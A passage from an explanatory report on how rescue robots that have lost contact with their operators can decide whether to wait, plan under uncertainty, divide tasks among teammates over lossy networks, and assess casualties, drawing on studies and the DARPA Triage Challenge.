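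The fixed end point can also matter a lot. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), a simulated drone with a 30-minute battery looked for people who had fallen overboard. Every second, the program checked whether the drone still had enough battery to return to its ship, and ended the search if it didn't. Designers could instead let a cheap search robot use its last energy to look in one more room. A robot that carries casualties out can't do this, because running out of power halfway would strand the passenger.

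### Should the robot wait for the link to return?

The example assumed that the link stays down. Suppose instead that it may come back, and that the operator may know something useful. As the previous section noted, even a one-minute wait ends A's chance and makes either B or C late. Any wait of one to 10 minutes therefore lowers the expected number of survivors from 1.6 to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. A longer wait makes both B and C late and lowers the total to 0.8.

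Waiting up to *w* minutes pays if

*P*(*w*) × *G* > *V*(0) − *V*(*w*)

Here *P*(*w*) is the chance that the link returns within *w* minutes. *G* is the average number of extra survivors the operator's knowledge would add if the link returned. *V*(0) is the value of the best plan if the robot starts now, and *V*(*w*) is its value if the robot first waits *w* minutes and learns nothing.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 for a wait of up to 10 minutes. The operator's knowledge must therefore add more than 0.8 survivors if the link has a 50% chance of returning in that time, or more than about 0.44 if the chance is 90%.

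A short wait for the operator would save fewer people on average than starting at once, even if the operator were certain to call back and knew exactly who would survive under each order. According to the table in the first section, B has a 0.4 chance of surviving even a late rescue, a further 0.4 chance of surviving only an early one, and a 0.2 chance of dying either way. The same goes for C. After the wait, the robot has time for only one early rescue, which this operator would give to someone who needs it to survive. If the two cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them needs it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The expected number of survivors is then 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.44, compared with 1.6 if the robot starts at once.

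Waiting can therefore be worthwhile in this example only if the operator knows something that isn't in the table, for instance that another team will reach B in five minutes or that a passage is about to collapse. The robot can often receive such news while it drives, so *G* should include only knowledge that would come too late to use if the robot had already set off. The argument for waiting is stronger if the first trip takes the robot out of radio range or commits it to something it can't undo.

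The formula is slightly too strict, because it charges for the whole wait even if the link returns early. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, give a fuller version for a software agent that asks a person to decide and acts alone if no answer arrives by time *T*:

*EU* = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *F*(*T*)] × [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

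In this formula, *f*(*t*) gives the likelihood of an answer at each moment, and *F*(*T*) is the chance of getting one by time *T*. *Q*ₕ is the expected quality of the human's decision, *Q*ₐ is that of the agent's own, and *W* is the loss from the delay so far. The first part covers every moment at which the person might answer, and the second covers the case where no answer comes. The agent computes the result for different values of *T* and picks the best *T*, which may be zero.

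Scerri and colleagues had learned from experience that a fixed time limit doesn't work well. Their agents helped a research group with its meetings, and an early version acted alone whenever its user failed to answer within five minutes. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A robot that keeps deciding to wait one more minute could make the same mistake, with much worse results. In the three-casualty example, each extra minute between the first and the tenth seems to add nothing to the loss, but the eleventh adds another 0.4.

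### How likely is the link to come back?

The chance of reconnection also changes as the silence continues. *SPARROW* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a robot whose route is blocked must decide whether to wait, take another route or spend time identifying the obstacle. If *S*(*c*) is the chance that a blockage lasts more than *c* seconds, then a blockage that has already lasted *c* seconds will last more than *u* seconds longer with probability *S*(*c* + *u*) / *S*(*c*). The same formula applies to radio silence.

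Suppose that out of 100 link failures in collapsed buildings, 70 end within a minute, 20 end between the first and the tenth minute, and 10 last longer. When the link fails, it has a 90% chance of returning within ten minutes. After one silent minute, 30 cases are left, and 20 of those end by minute ten, so the chance of a return by then has dropped to 67%. These numbers are invented, but a robot could estimate real ones from its own records. It could include outages that had not ended when its record stopped, as Sahak and colleagues do for obstacles that had not cleared when their robot drove away.

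A wheeled robot learned separate estimates of how long people and chairs would block its way. People moved away after 40 seconds on average, while chairs stayed for more than five minutes. The robot made 50 trips with each of four methods in a campus atrium measuring about 22 by 21 metres. Trips took an average of 144.8 seconds with the new planner, 182.3 with an earlier planner that considered only the current blockage, 204.6 when the robot always took another route, and 220.7 when it always waited. The robot waited 24.1 seconds per trip with the new planner, compared with 66.8 with the earlier one.

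So always waiting was the slowest method, although waiting was sometimes right. A robot that could tell jamming from a brief obstruction would benefit in the same way as one that can tell a chair from a person, although the experiment did not involve casualties or radio. As the first section explained, jamming and obstruction may be hard for the robot to tell apart.

### What if the robot isn't sure what is there?

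Everything so far has assumed that the robot knows where the casualties are and roughly how they are doing. A Markov decision process models a series of decisions in which the results of actions are uncertain but the current situation is known. Sun, Argon and Ziya used one for triage and found that the resulting policies did substantially better than simpler benchmarks. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot has only noisy observations of the current situation.

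Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, applied the model to a simulated robot searching rooms for victims. A POMDP consists of the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| States | The possible situations | The robot's position, the positions of landmarks such as doors, whether each one has a victim behind it, and which ones the robot has checked |
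| Actions | What the robot can do | Move forward or backward, turn, or scan for a victim |
| Transition model | The probability of each new state after an action | The robot moves with random errors, while the landmarks and victims stay put |
| Observations | What the sensors may report | Distance and direction to landmarks, and signs of a victim |
| Observation model | The probability of each report in each state | Distances are noisy, and the scanner can miss a victim or give a false alarm |
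| Rewards | What each action is worth in each state | A fixed reward for each victim found, plus smaller terms for efficient driving |
| Discount factor | How much less a reward counts if it comes later | A number between 0 and 1 |

Since the robot doesn't know the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After taking action *a* and getting observation *o*, it updates the belief *b* with Bayes' rule:

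*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state *s*′ after the action. The first factor then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the state fits the observation. The sign ∝ means that the robot scales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance that someone is in a room. Its scanner detects a person in 90% of occupied rooms and gives a false alarm in 20% of empty ones. If the scan finds nothing, the probability that someone is there falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 11%. If the scan is positive, it rises to about 82%. The robot might sensibly skip the room after a negative scan and enter it after a positive one.

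The best action is the one with the highest expected reward now plus the expected value of the belief it leads to:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [*R*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)]

Here *R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward and *γ* is the discount factor. The formula accounts for the value of information. A scan is worth doing, even though it saves nobody directly, if its result could lead to a better choice later and the delay doesn't lose more than that choice would gain. In the three-casualty example, the delay from a one-minute scan before setting off would reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.4, the same as a one-minute wait. Scanning while driving would avoid this loss.

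Solving the formula exactly is usually impossible, because there are far too many possible beliefs. One common approximation, called POMCP, needs only a simulator of the world. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) describes it as a way to plan without writing out all the probabilities. It works roughly like this:

1. Pick one possible state at random, with likelier states picked more often.
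2. Simulate a series of actions and observations from that state, and add up the rewards.
3. Repeat this many times, concentrating on the actions that have done well so far.
4. Carry out the action with the best average, update the belief with the real observation, and start again.

Halving the typical error in these averages takes about four times as many simulations, which is a problem when the robot has a small computer and casualties are dying. Lee and colleagues reduced the number needed by calculating some of the uncertainty exactly, including the probability of a victim at each landmark, instead of sampling it. Their planner did about as well with 100 simulations per decision as the standard one did with 1,500. It also used 50 samples to represent the robot's belief, compared with the standard planner's 10,000. In one typical run, the robot using the standard planner never reached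 a room that very probably contained a victim.

However, this planner would not be much use for choosing between A and B, because it gives every victim the same reward and treats their condition as fixed. Designers would have to add each casualty's condition to the states, its decline to the transition model and the chance of survival to the rewards, and they would need reliable figures for all three. If the figures are poor, a POMDP can give a precise answer to the wrong problem, and a simpler schedule with a check on its estimates may be safer.

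### Replanning when new casualties turn up

A plan can go out of date before the robot finishes it. The simplest remedy is to solve the problem again after each trip, based on the current time and who is still inside.

Suppose the robot comes out with B at minute 10, having discovered a fourth casualty, D. Fetching D takes 10 minutes, and D has a 0.9 chance of surviving if brought out by minute 20 and a 0.1 chance after that. If the robot keeps to its plan and fetches C next, it adds 0.9 to the expected number of survivors (0.8 for C and 0.1 for D). If it fetches D first, it adds 1.3 (0.9 for D and 0.4 for C), so it should change its plan.

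D should go first because waiting would lower D's chance of survival by 0.8 and C's by only 0.4. If D's chance after minute 20 were 0.6, C should go first because D would lose less than C by waiting, even though D would have the better chance of survival at either time.

Replanning is harder in the middle of a trip because turning back wastes the distance already driven, and the robot has to include this in its calculation. It also needs a way to avoid switching back and forth between equal options such as B and C.

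In simulations by Sahak and colleagues, a robot reached its goal 26% faster when it replanned at every decision point than when it replanned only after finding its way blocked. But replanning takes time. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) tested a program that plans routes for a fleet of search drones from a map of where victims are likely to be. Replanning in flight gained 5 to 7 percentage points. When all the replanning had to share a fixed amount of time, though, the loss from dividing that time outweighed the benefit of the new information. A robot should therefore plan while it drives, if its computer can manage both.

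The same study found that the planner coped with random errors in the map but not with systematic ones. This makes sense because random errors partly cancel out over a long route, whereas a consistent error keeps sending the drones to the wrong places, even if they replan from the same map. The planner also assumed that a drone always detects a victim in a cell it visits, and it didn't lower the probability that a cell contained a victim after a drone found it empty. The paper identifies a belief update of the kind described above as the natural next step.

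### Tests in search and rescue

Computed routes also outperformed fixed ones in other recent simulations. *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) compared four ways of routing a monitoring drone. In one setting, replanning during the flight scored 0.656, compared with 0.557 for a plan made in advance, 0.449 for a back-and-forth "lawnmower" pattern and 0.413 for a straight route. The order was the same in the seven other settings reported alongside it, although the simulation used a deliberately simple model of the drone's sensors. In the man-overboard simulation, fixed zigzag and back-and-forth patterns had the lowest success rates whatever the wind, because they didn't adapt well to people drifting apart.

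Field tests are rarer and much smaller. *A^SAR* (2025) presents a planner that looks for the path with the shortest expected time to detection within a limited path length. On 8 September 2025, researchers dropped a manikin into Lake Ontario and let it drift for an hour. The planner used a drift prediction from wind and current models to compute a path for a fixed-wing drone. The drone found the manikin in 150 seconds, within 20% of the planner's forecast. This is encouraging because the forecast was roughly accurate outside a simulation, but it was only one trial with one target.

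*GLIDE* (2025) comes closer to a rescue on land. In outdoor trials, one drone located a victim and sent the position to a ground robot, while another scouted the terrain so that the ground robot could find a way through. The trials used two obstacle layouts, a U-shaped corridor of parked vehicles and a straight barrier. Each layout had only one victim, so the ground robot never had to choose whom to help first.

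## How can several robots share the work without talking to each other?

A second robot helps only if it does different work from the first. Suppose two robots enter the building in the three-casualty example and each follows the best plan for a single robot. Both go to B, then C, then A, so they bring no one out sooner than one robot would, and the expected number of survivors stays at 1.6. If one robot goes straight to A while the other fetches B and then C, all three casualties come out by minute 20, and the expected number of survivors rises to 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9. No plan can do better, because this one gives every casualty their best chance.

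Multi-robot task allocation is the problem of deciding which robot does which task, and in what order. A central computer can make these decisions for the whole team, but then every robot depends on its link to that computer. In decentralized methods, each robot decides for itself, using its own data and whatever messages reach it. Robots that have lost contact with their operator may still be in radio range of each other, and these methods let them use that link.

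### Dividing tasks by auction

Many methods work like an auction. Each robot bids on each task, and an auctioneer gives the task to the best bidder. A robot's bid is better if it is closer to the task or otherwise better placed to do it. In Nanjanath and Gini's simulations, the robots bid again on all unfinished tasks whenever one of them completed a task, so a robot delayed by an obstacle could lose some of its remaining tasks to the others.

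The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) does without the auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced it for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Every robot keeps a list of the tasks it intends to do, called its bundle, and a table with the highest bid it has heard of for each task, who made that bid and when. The robots then go through these steps:

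1. Each robot adds the task that would raise its own total score the most, given the tasks already in its bundle. It can add a task only if its bid beats the one in its table. It continues until the bundle is full or no task would help.
2. It sends its table to the robots in range.
3. It compares the tables it receives with its own and keeps the winning bid for each task. A fixed rule settles ties, for example in favour of the lower robot number. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls such a rule standard.
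4. A robot that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because its bids on those assumed that it would do the lost task too.
5. The robots rebuild their bundles and repeat the process until the tables stop changing.

In the three-casualty example, both robots start by putting B and C in their bundles and bidding 0.8 on each. Robot 1 wins both ties. Robot 2 drops B and C, can't outbid robot 1 on either, and takes A with a bid of 0.3. Robot 1 doesn't compete for A, because fetching A after B and C would add nothing. This is the best plan, with 1.9 expected survivors.

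Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable conditions on how the robots score tasks, the process ends with no two robots holding the same task. According to *Performance of the Asynchronous Consensus Based Bundle Algorithm in Lossy Network Environments* (Rantanen, Modares and colleagues, 2018), this guarantee requires a connected network that loses no messages. Under these conditions, the total score is at least half of the best possible. In the example, that guarantees only half of 1.9, or 0.95, which is much lower than the actual result and lower than what a single robot achieves in the worst order.

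### What happens when messages get lost

Rantanen and colleagues simulated drones that used an asynchronous version of CBBA (ACBBA), in which each robot works at its own pace. The drones sent messages over Wi-Fi without confirming delivery. Several drones often ended up with the same task, because the program treated the absence of new messages as a sign that everyone agreed. Larger teams had more duplicate assignments, mainly because the drones' transmissions collided. *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, 2019) again found duplicate assignments under realistic network conditions.

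If no message gets through in the three-casualty example, both robots keep B and C, and the total falls back to 1.6. Lost messages can also leave a casualty with no robot at all. Suppose robot 2 wins C but then loses a task it added to its bundle before C. It drops C as well, but the message saying so never reaches robot 1, whose table still lists robot 2 as the winner, so neither robot goes to C. This is often worse than a duplicate, because two robots that arrive at the same casualty can discover the mistake, but no robot is at C to notice that the casualty was missed.

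*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. In one test, four simulated robots had to divide ten known targets before setting off. A plan counted as complete if every target was on exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table shows the results of 100 attempts per method.

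| Method | How the robots divide the targets | Complete plans, no messages lost | Complete plans, half lost | Stable plans, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | They exchange bids, as described above | 100 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance impact (PI) | They compare how much each target adds to a route | 97 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm (DGA) | They improve plans for the whole team by trial and error, and exchange them | 100 | 5 | 4 |
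| HIPC | Each predicts its teammates' plans, and they exchange claims to correct mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each computes the whole team's plan with the same fixed method | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. DMCHBA sent no messages in this test, so lost messages could not affect it, and all the robots started with the same list of targets and positions. The result still shows that robots with the same information and method can divide their work without communicating.

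Performance fell much less when the robots could move and correct their plans on the way. When they lost 40% of their messages, the longest route any robot had to travel grew by about 11% with the genetic algorithm and 13% with DMCHBA. Across all the tests with poor communication, the three methods that kept this longest route shortest averaged 1.4 to 1.7 duplicate visits per mission. Each duplicate visit wasted only a few steps, because the targets didn't get worse while they waited. The same mistakes would be more serious in a rescue, because casualties do get worse.

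The choice of method matters more when the network is bad. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* compared six auction algorithms and found that methods that perform similarly over a perfect network can degrade differently as the network fails. Cao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors*, also simulated corrupted data and delays. Like Lott and Honary, they found that the genetic algorithm was best at keeping the longest route short.

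### How far ahead should a robot claim tasks?

A robot that claims many tasks in advance can plan an efficient route, but its claims cause more trouble if other robots miss changes to them. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested this in 300 simulated missions with ten targets each. With the task-allocation algorithm ACBBA, losing a quarter of the messages increased the total distance travelled by 19.7% if robots claimed one target at a time, and by 64.7% if they could claim up to 12. The limit that gave the shortest total distance fell from 12 targets to two.

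The longest route any robot travelled was shortest when robots claimed one target at a time, with or without message loss. This seems to favour short bundles for rescue, where finishing early usually matters more than total distance, but a deadline can change that, as the three-casualty example shows. If each robot claims only one casualty, robot 1 takes B and robot 2 takes C, because C has a better chance than A. Both robots return at minute 10, too late to save A, so the total is 1.6. Robot 2 sets off for A in time only if robot 1 has claimed C as well as B.

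Few of these experiments include deadlines. *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (Mendoza, Su and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It simulated up to 100 delivery drones with tasks that arrived over time. Each drone used local information to choose the task it estimated would add the most to the team's result. The drones completed a competitive share of their tasks even with sparse communication. Their work was easier than a rescue in one way, because a parcel is worth the same at any time before its deadline.

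### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

If robots are likely to receive almost no messages from each other, it may be better to divide the work before the mission. *Development of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes two "playbook" methods for teams in which far fewer than one message in 100 gets through. One divides the work by area.

With fixed areas, robots don't need to agree on who is hurt or how badly, but casualties may not be spread evenly. If casualties A, B and C are all in one robot's area, that robot works alone while its teammate searches empty rooms. The team therefore needs another rule, such as that a robot with nothing left to do enters the neighbouring area and starts at the far end.

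Operators can also assign roles, such as having a drone search while a ground robot carries. This suits robots with different equipment, but the team may have no replacement if its only carrier breaks down.

A more flexible method is for every robot to compute the best plan for the whole team and use robot numbers to decide who takes which part. In the three-casualty example, the lowest-numbered robot could take the part with the most expected survivors. Robot 1 would then fetch B and C while robot 2 fetches A, and the team would reach 1.9 expected survivors without exchanging a message.

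This works only if the robots have the same information. Suppose robot 2 knows where everyone is but has the travel times for A and B swapped, so that fetching A seems to take 10 minutes and fetching B 20. It calculates that the best plan is for robot 1 to fetch A and C and for robot 2 to fetch B. Robot 1, which has the correct times, also goes to B first, so neither robot reaches A in time and the total is 1.6.

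Even correct new information can cause the same problem, because a robot that changes its plan becomes harder for the others to predict. To reduce this risk, robots can divide the tasks using the last list they all shared, and use later discoveries only to reorder their own share. They would sometimes miss a better plan, but would be less likely to leave someone with no robot.

### Checking whether a teammate has failed

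An agreed split also depends on every robot doing its part. Suppose the robot that should fetch B and C breaks down before it reaches anyone. The other robot brings out A at minute 20. If it then stops because it has finished its share, the expected number of survivors is 0.3. If it checks whether B and C are outside and finds that they aren't, it can fetch them by minutes 30 and 40, which raises that number to 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1.

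| What the two robots do | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| One fetches A, the other B and then C | 1.9 |
| Both follow the single-robot plan | 1.6 |
| They split the tasks, but the robot for A breaks down | 1.6 |
| They split the tasks, the robot for B and C breaks down, and the other checks at minute 20 | 1.1 |
| They split the tasks, the robot for B and C breaks down, and the other never checks | 0.3 |

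A more cautious plan would send one robot to B and then C, and the other to C and then B. The team gives up A but gets 1.6 even if one robot fails at the start. If each robot independently has the same chance of failing at the start, the split with a check is better than this plan when that chance is below 37.5%. Without the check, the limit is about 19%, or half as high.

In this example the check takes no extra time, because both robots are due at the entrance at minute 20 anyway. In a larger building, the team could agree on a time and place to meet inside, but robots might have to interrupt their work or make a detour to get there. They also need a rule for when a teammate doesn't appear, since it may only be late. It usually makes sense to treat the missing robot's tasks as undone, because an unnecessary trip is less harmful than leaving someone behind, unless the trip would delay help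 for another casualty.

Robots can also learn from watching each other. If robot 2 sees robot 1 drive towards B, it can head for A without any message. But if each robot waits to see what the other does, even a one-minute delay loses A's only chance. It is also too late for A if both robots choose B and find out only when they meet there. A fixed rule should therefore decide the first move, and the robots can use what they see to correct the plan later.

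If a robot finds an empty spot where B should be, a teammate may have taken B, B may have crawled away, or the map may be wrong. HIPC, one of the methods in Lott and Honary's comparison, deals with a similar uncertainty about teammates. Each robot predicts its teammates' plans and compares its predictions with the plans they report. If a teammate repeatedly departs from these predictions, the robot temporarily stops predicting that teammate's plans but still respects the tasks the teammate claims.

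### Relays

A team can instead try to restore contact by using some robots as relays, which pass messages between others that are out of range of each other. Rantanen and colleagues mention a version of CBBA that plans for relays as well as tasks.

A robot that stays in place as a relay can't carry casualties. In the three-casualty example, using one of the two robots to keep the operator in contact reduces the expected number of survivors from 1.9 to 1.6. The relay is worth using only if the operator's knowledge would add more than 0.3 expected survivors.

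A robot can drop small radios on its way in, which serve the same purpose without tying up a robot. But it can carry only a limited number, and if they form a single chain, one faulty radio can cut off everything beyond it. Radios placed outside can also help, as the two rooftop repeaters did at the chemical plant described in the first section.

### Robots that worked out of contact

The US Army Research Laboratory tested two ground robots outdoors between July and October 2014. *Experiments Toward the Application of Multi-Robot Systems to Disaster-Relief Scenarios* (Gregory, Fink and colleagues, 2015) describes how a tracked robot and a wheeled one photographed sites and looked for a radio transmitter, which stood in for an injured person's phone. Operators marked the places to visit and safe places to return to. Radio coverage was limited, so the robots eventually had to come back into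 range to deliver what they had found before it went out of date.

The report maps nine trials in detail and notes an accurate position for the transmitter in five. Operators sometimes had to intervene. Grass was a known difficulty because the laser scanners could register single blades as obstacles, leaving the robot unable to find a path. If navigation failed, the robot could return to a safe place, so a failure didn't necessarily end its mission.

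Loss of contact was a central part of the test in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge (2018 to 2021), the underground contest for which Rouček and colleagues built the robots described in the first section. A find earned points only after its location reached the team's operator near the entrance, who submitted it. A robot that found something out of range therefore had to go back or send its report through relays, and several teams had their robots drop radios along the way. Drone batteries ran down quickly, and a drone that had to return the same way could spend only about half of its flight time on the way in.

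The contest showed that teams of robots could search real tunnels with poor communication, but they were looking for objects and didn't have to carry anyone out. In their survey *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue*, Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020) judged robots safe and capable enough for full autonomy in searching, but not in rescuing. They also found that most results with several robots came from simulations or simplified scenarios.

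Lott and Honary's 2026 experiments were also simulations, on a grid without obstacles. Their robots warned each other before each move to avoid collisions, and the simulation never dropped these warnings, even when it dropped most other messages. Real robots without radio would have to avoid each other using only their sensors, and in a narrow passage one might block another that is carrying a casualty out.

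## How well can a robot tell who is hurt and how badly?

The methods in the last two sections need figures such as a 0.8 chance of survival, which a robot in a collapsed building would have to estimate from its sensor data. The best evidence of how well robots assess casualties comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a contest that ran from November 2023 to November 2026. The robots could find casualties in realistic scenes and give medics a head start. But they often misjudged particular injuries, even severe bleeding, which can kill within minutes.

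### What robots had to do in the Triage Challenge

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describes a competition set in the first few minutes after a disaster, when there are too many casualties for responders to examine everyone in time. Teams sent drones and ground robots onto a course with actors and lifelike dummies who had simulated injuries. The robots had to find these casualties and report their injuries, alertness, heart rate and breathing without touching anyone. Ground robots had to stay at least 2 metres away, and the heaviest drones at least 10 metres. Courses could include darkness, smoke, loud noise and casualties under a shallow layer of rubble.

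The software had to find, assess and sort casualties without human help. Team members could not mark a suspicious area in an image, or confirm or reject a category that the software proposed. They also could not speak to casualties through the robots or use the internet during a run. The rules for driving and flying were looser. Teams could steer their robots on some courses and carry the sensors by hand on three of them. But to reach the deciding rounds, a team had to leave navigation to the software for at least 60% of each run on the first three courses.

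In the final, the robots first sorted casualties into five categories:

| Category | Signs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, bleeding | Blood oozing, squirting or pooling, or blood on at least four parts of the body | Needs treatment within 5 minutes |
| Urgent, airway | Signs such as gasping, wheezing or more than 35 breaths a minute | Needs treatment within 10 minutes |
| Non-urgent, walking | No urgent signs, and able to stand or walk | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated |
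| Non-urgent, not walking | No urgent signs, but unable to stand or walk | Should survive at least 25 minutes untreated |
| Deceased | No detectable vital signs and no response | None |

This resembles START, but the two urgent categories also tell a medic which problem to treat.

### How DARPA scored the final

Each team began with four short courses, called gates. They tested how well the robots could find casualties, sort them quickly, assess their injuries in detail and measure their vital signs. The score for finding casualties was

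*S* = 100 × max(0, Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − 0.5 *K*ᵢ) / (*C* × *T*))

Here *C* is the number of casualties and *T* is the number of five-second intervals in the run. *L*ᵢ is the number of casualties found by the end of interval *i*, and *K*ᵢ is the number of false reports by then. The score for quick sorting worked the same way, but counted only casualties placed in the right category. Finding people early earned more, and each false report cancelled half of a correct one. A team could score about 50 by immediately finding half of the casualties and no more, or by finding all of them halfway through the run, although these results are very different for the people still waiting.

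The four best teams moved on to courses with human medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the aim as learning how robots can help medics triage more accurately and quickly. The robots searched alone for the first 10 minutes. Then the medics went in, with the robots' findings on a phone or tablet. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a preset time of death, which a medic could prevent by arriving early enough to treat the injury. The score had five parts:

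| Share of score | What counted |
|---|---|
| 20% | Severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time |
| 25% | How quickly and accurately the robots located casualties |
| 25% | How quickly and accurately the robots first sorted them |
| 15% | Whether the evacuation priorities were right after treatment |
| 15% | Whether the system picked the right casualties for the first evacuation vehicles |

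A team earned 15 extra points if its robots navigated by themselves for at least 60% of the run.

The robots sent their findings to the team's base station, and the medics decided whom to treat and treated them. A finding could earn points only after it reached DARPA's scoring computer. The contest therefore tested assessment, but not whether a cut-off robot can choose well between casualties.

The list for the first evacuation vehicles came closest to such a choice. The system had to name who should get the 4 to 12 available seats. A seat counted if it went to a casualty who was alive but unresponsive, which was the top evacuation priority. All such casualties counted equally, regardless of their distance or chances of survival. START has the same gap, because it does not rank casualties with red tags.

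DARPA also required teams to make drones land on the spot if they lost their link indoors, because the usual default of flying home would probably cause a crash. A drone that had landed on the course could not take off again during that run, so losing the link ended its search.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 event had two courses, a crashed transport aircraft and an ambush at night. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives these scores for the best six of the nine teams:

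| Team | Aircraft crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART (Battelle, a research organisation) | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout (University of Maryland) | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO (University of Pennsylvania) | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron (Carnegie Mellon University) | 176 | 181 | 357 |

A robot's performance in one kind of scene is a poor guide to its performance in another. DART won the crash scene by a wide margin but came fourth in the night scene, while UAS-DTU came sixth in the crash scene and almost won the night scene.

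The points can't be converted into a percentage of correct findings. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct answer about severe bleeding earned 4 points, plus up to 2 more if it was given early, and a wrong answer lost 2. Even without the bonus, a robot that tossed a coin for every casualty would have gained an average of 1 point per casualty, so a positive score doesn't prove that a robot can detect bleeding.

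RoboScout won the final on 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, narrowly beating DART. According to Herschbach (2026), the scenes included a military compound, a neighbourhood after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure. The team won $1.5 million, plus $12,500 for measuring vital signs. Its drones and four-legged robots carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. Its Triage AI program combines live and earlier observations to estimate each casualty's condition, including aspects the sensors can't observe directly.

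As of 22 November 2026, DARPA had not posted scores for the final, so the size of RoboScout's lead and the accuracy of its findings were unknown. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, called the event decisive proof that teams of humans and machines do better than the alternatives. But the rules included no runs by medics without robots, so the scores alone could not show how much the robots helped.

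Tucker (2026) describes an earlier trial of the system, in a mock pile-up of 13 vehicles in Virginia with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three four-legged robots examined the scene for 10 minutes while two medics watched coloured pins appear on their tablets. Red pins meant high need, yellow meant lower need and black meant dead. One robot asked a casualty to move her arms, photographed her and told her that a medic would come soon. The medics then divided the casualties between themselves by number and ran in.

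One of the medics, James Martin, called the live pictures from a distance "game-changing", but he was judging from a single demonstration, again without a comparison group. While he was treating a manikin with a severed arm, a second wound, in the thigh, began to spurt blood as he cut away the clothing. A robot that has to keep its distance can easily miss an injury like that.

### Which signs robots detect well and badly

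The University of Pennsylvania's team, which appears as PRONTO in DARPA's *System Competition Teams*, has published detailed and frank test results. Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, describe a drone that spots people from above and wheeled robots that examine them up close. The team compared three image-recognition methods on its own collection of pictures of simulated injuries. The best method for each sign reached these accuracies:

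| Sign | Accuracy of the best method |
|---|---|
| Head injury | 83.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6% |
| Torso injury | 74.6% |
| Arm injury | 68.7% |
| Leg injury | 64.2% |
| Severe bleeding | 50.5% |

The other two methods got severe bleeding right in 47.8% and 43.9% of cases. Since the only possible answers were yes and no, none of the three did much better or worse than a coin toss. The figures also combine missed bleeds with false alarms, although a missed bleed may lead to a death and a false alarm wastes a trip.

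Heart rate was difficult to measure too. One method looked for tiny changes in skin colour as blood pulsed through it, but it often took 45 seconds and failed when the camera had no clear view of skin. A neural network gave believable results at first, but the team then noticed that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was. Such a program can seem accurate on calm, healthy test subjects but miss the racing heart of someone who is bleeding to death. Radar worked better on people who sat still, so in 2025 the robots used a loudspeaker to ask casualties not to move, although not every badly injured person can keep still.

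Breathing was easier to measure. A thermal camera that tracked warm air around the nose matched a chest sensor about 90% of the time, but it needed a view of the face, and the surrounding air had to be clearly colder or warmer than breath.

In 2024, the robots sent pictures to a base station because the software that recognised injuries needed more memory than the robots had. The software took up to 30 seconds per casualty, and all the robots shared it. A robot that lost its link to the base station could not have recognised injuries. In 2025, the team used smaller programs that ran on the robots, so a robot could finish an assessment while out of contact. It stored its findings and passed them on when it had a strong connection to the base station or another robot.

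A user still told each robot when it was in the right position to start measuring vital signs, and Hughes and colleagues were working on having the ground robots drive to casualties by themselves. If cut off, a robot like this could assess the person in front of it but would have trouble reaching the next one.

### How a Bayesian network fills in missing signs

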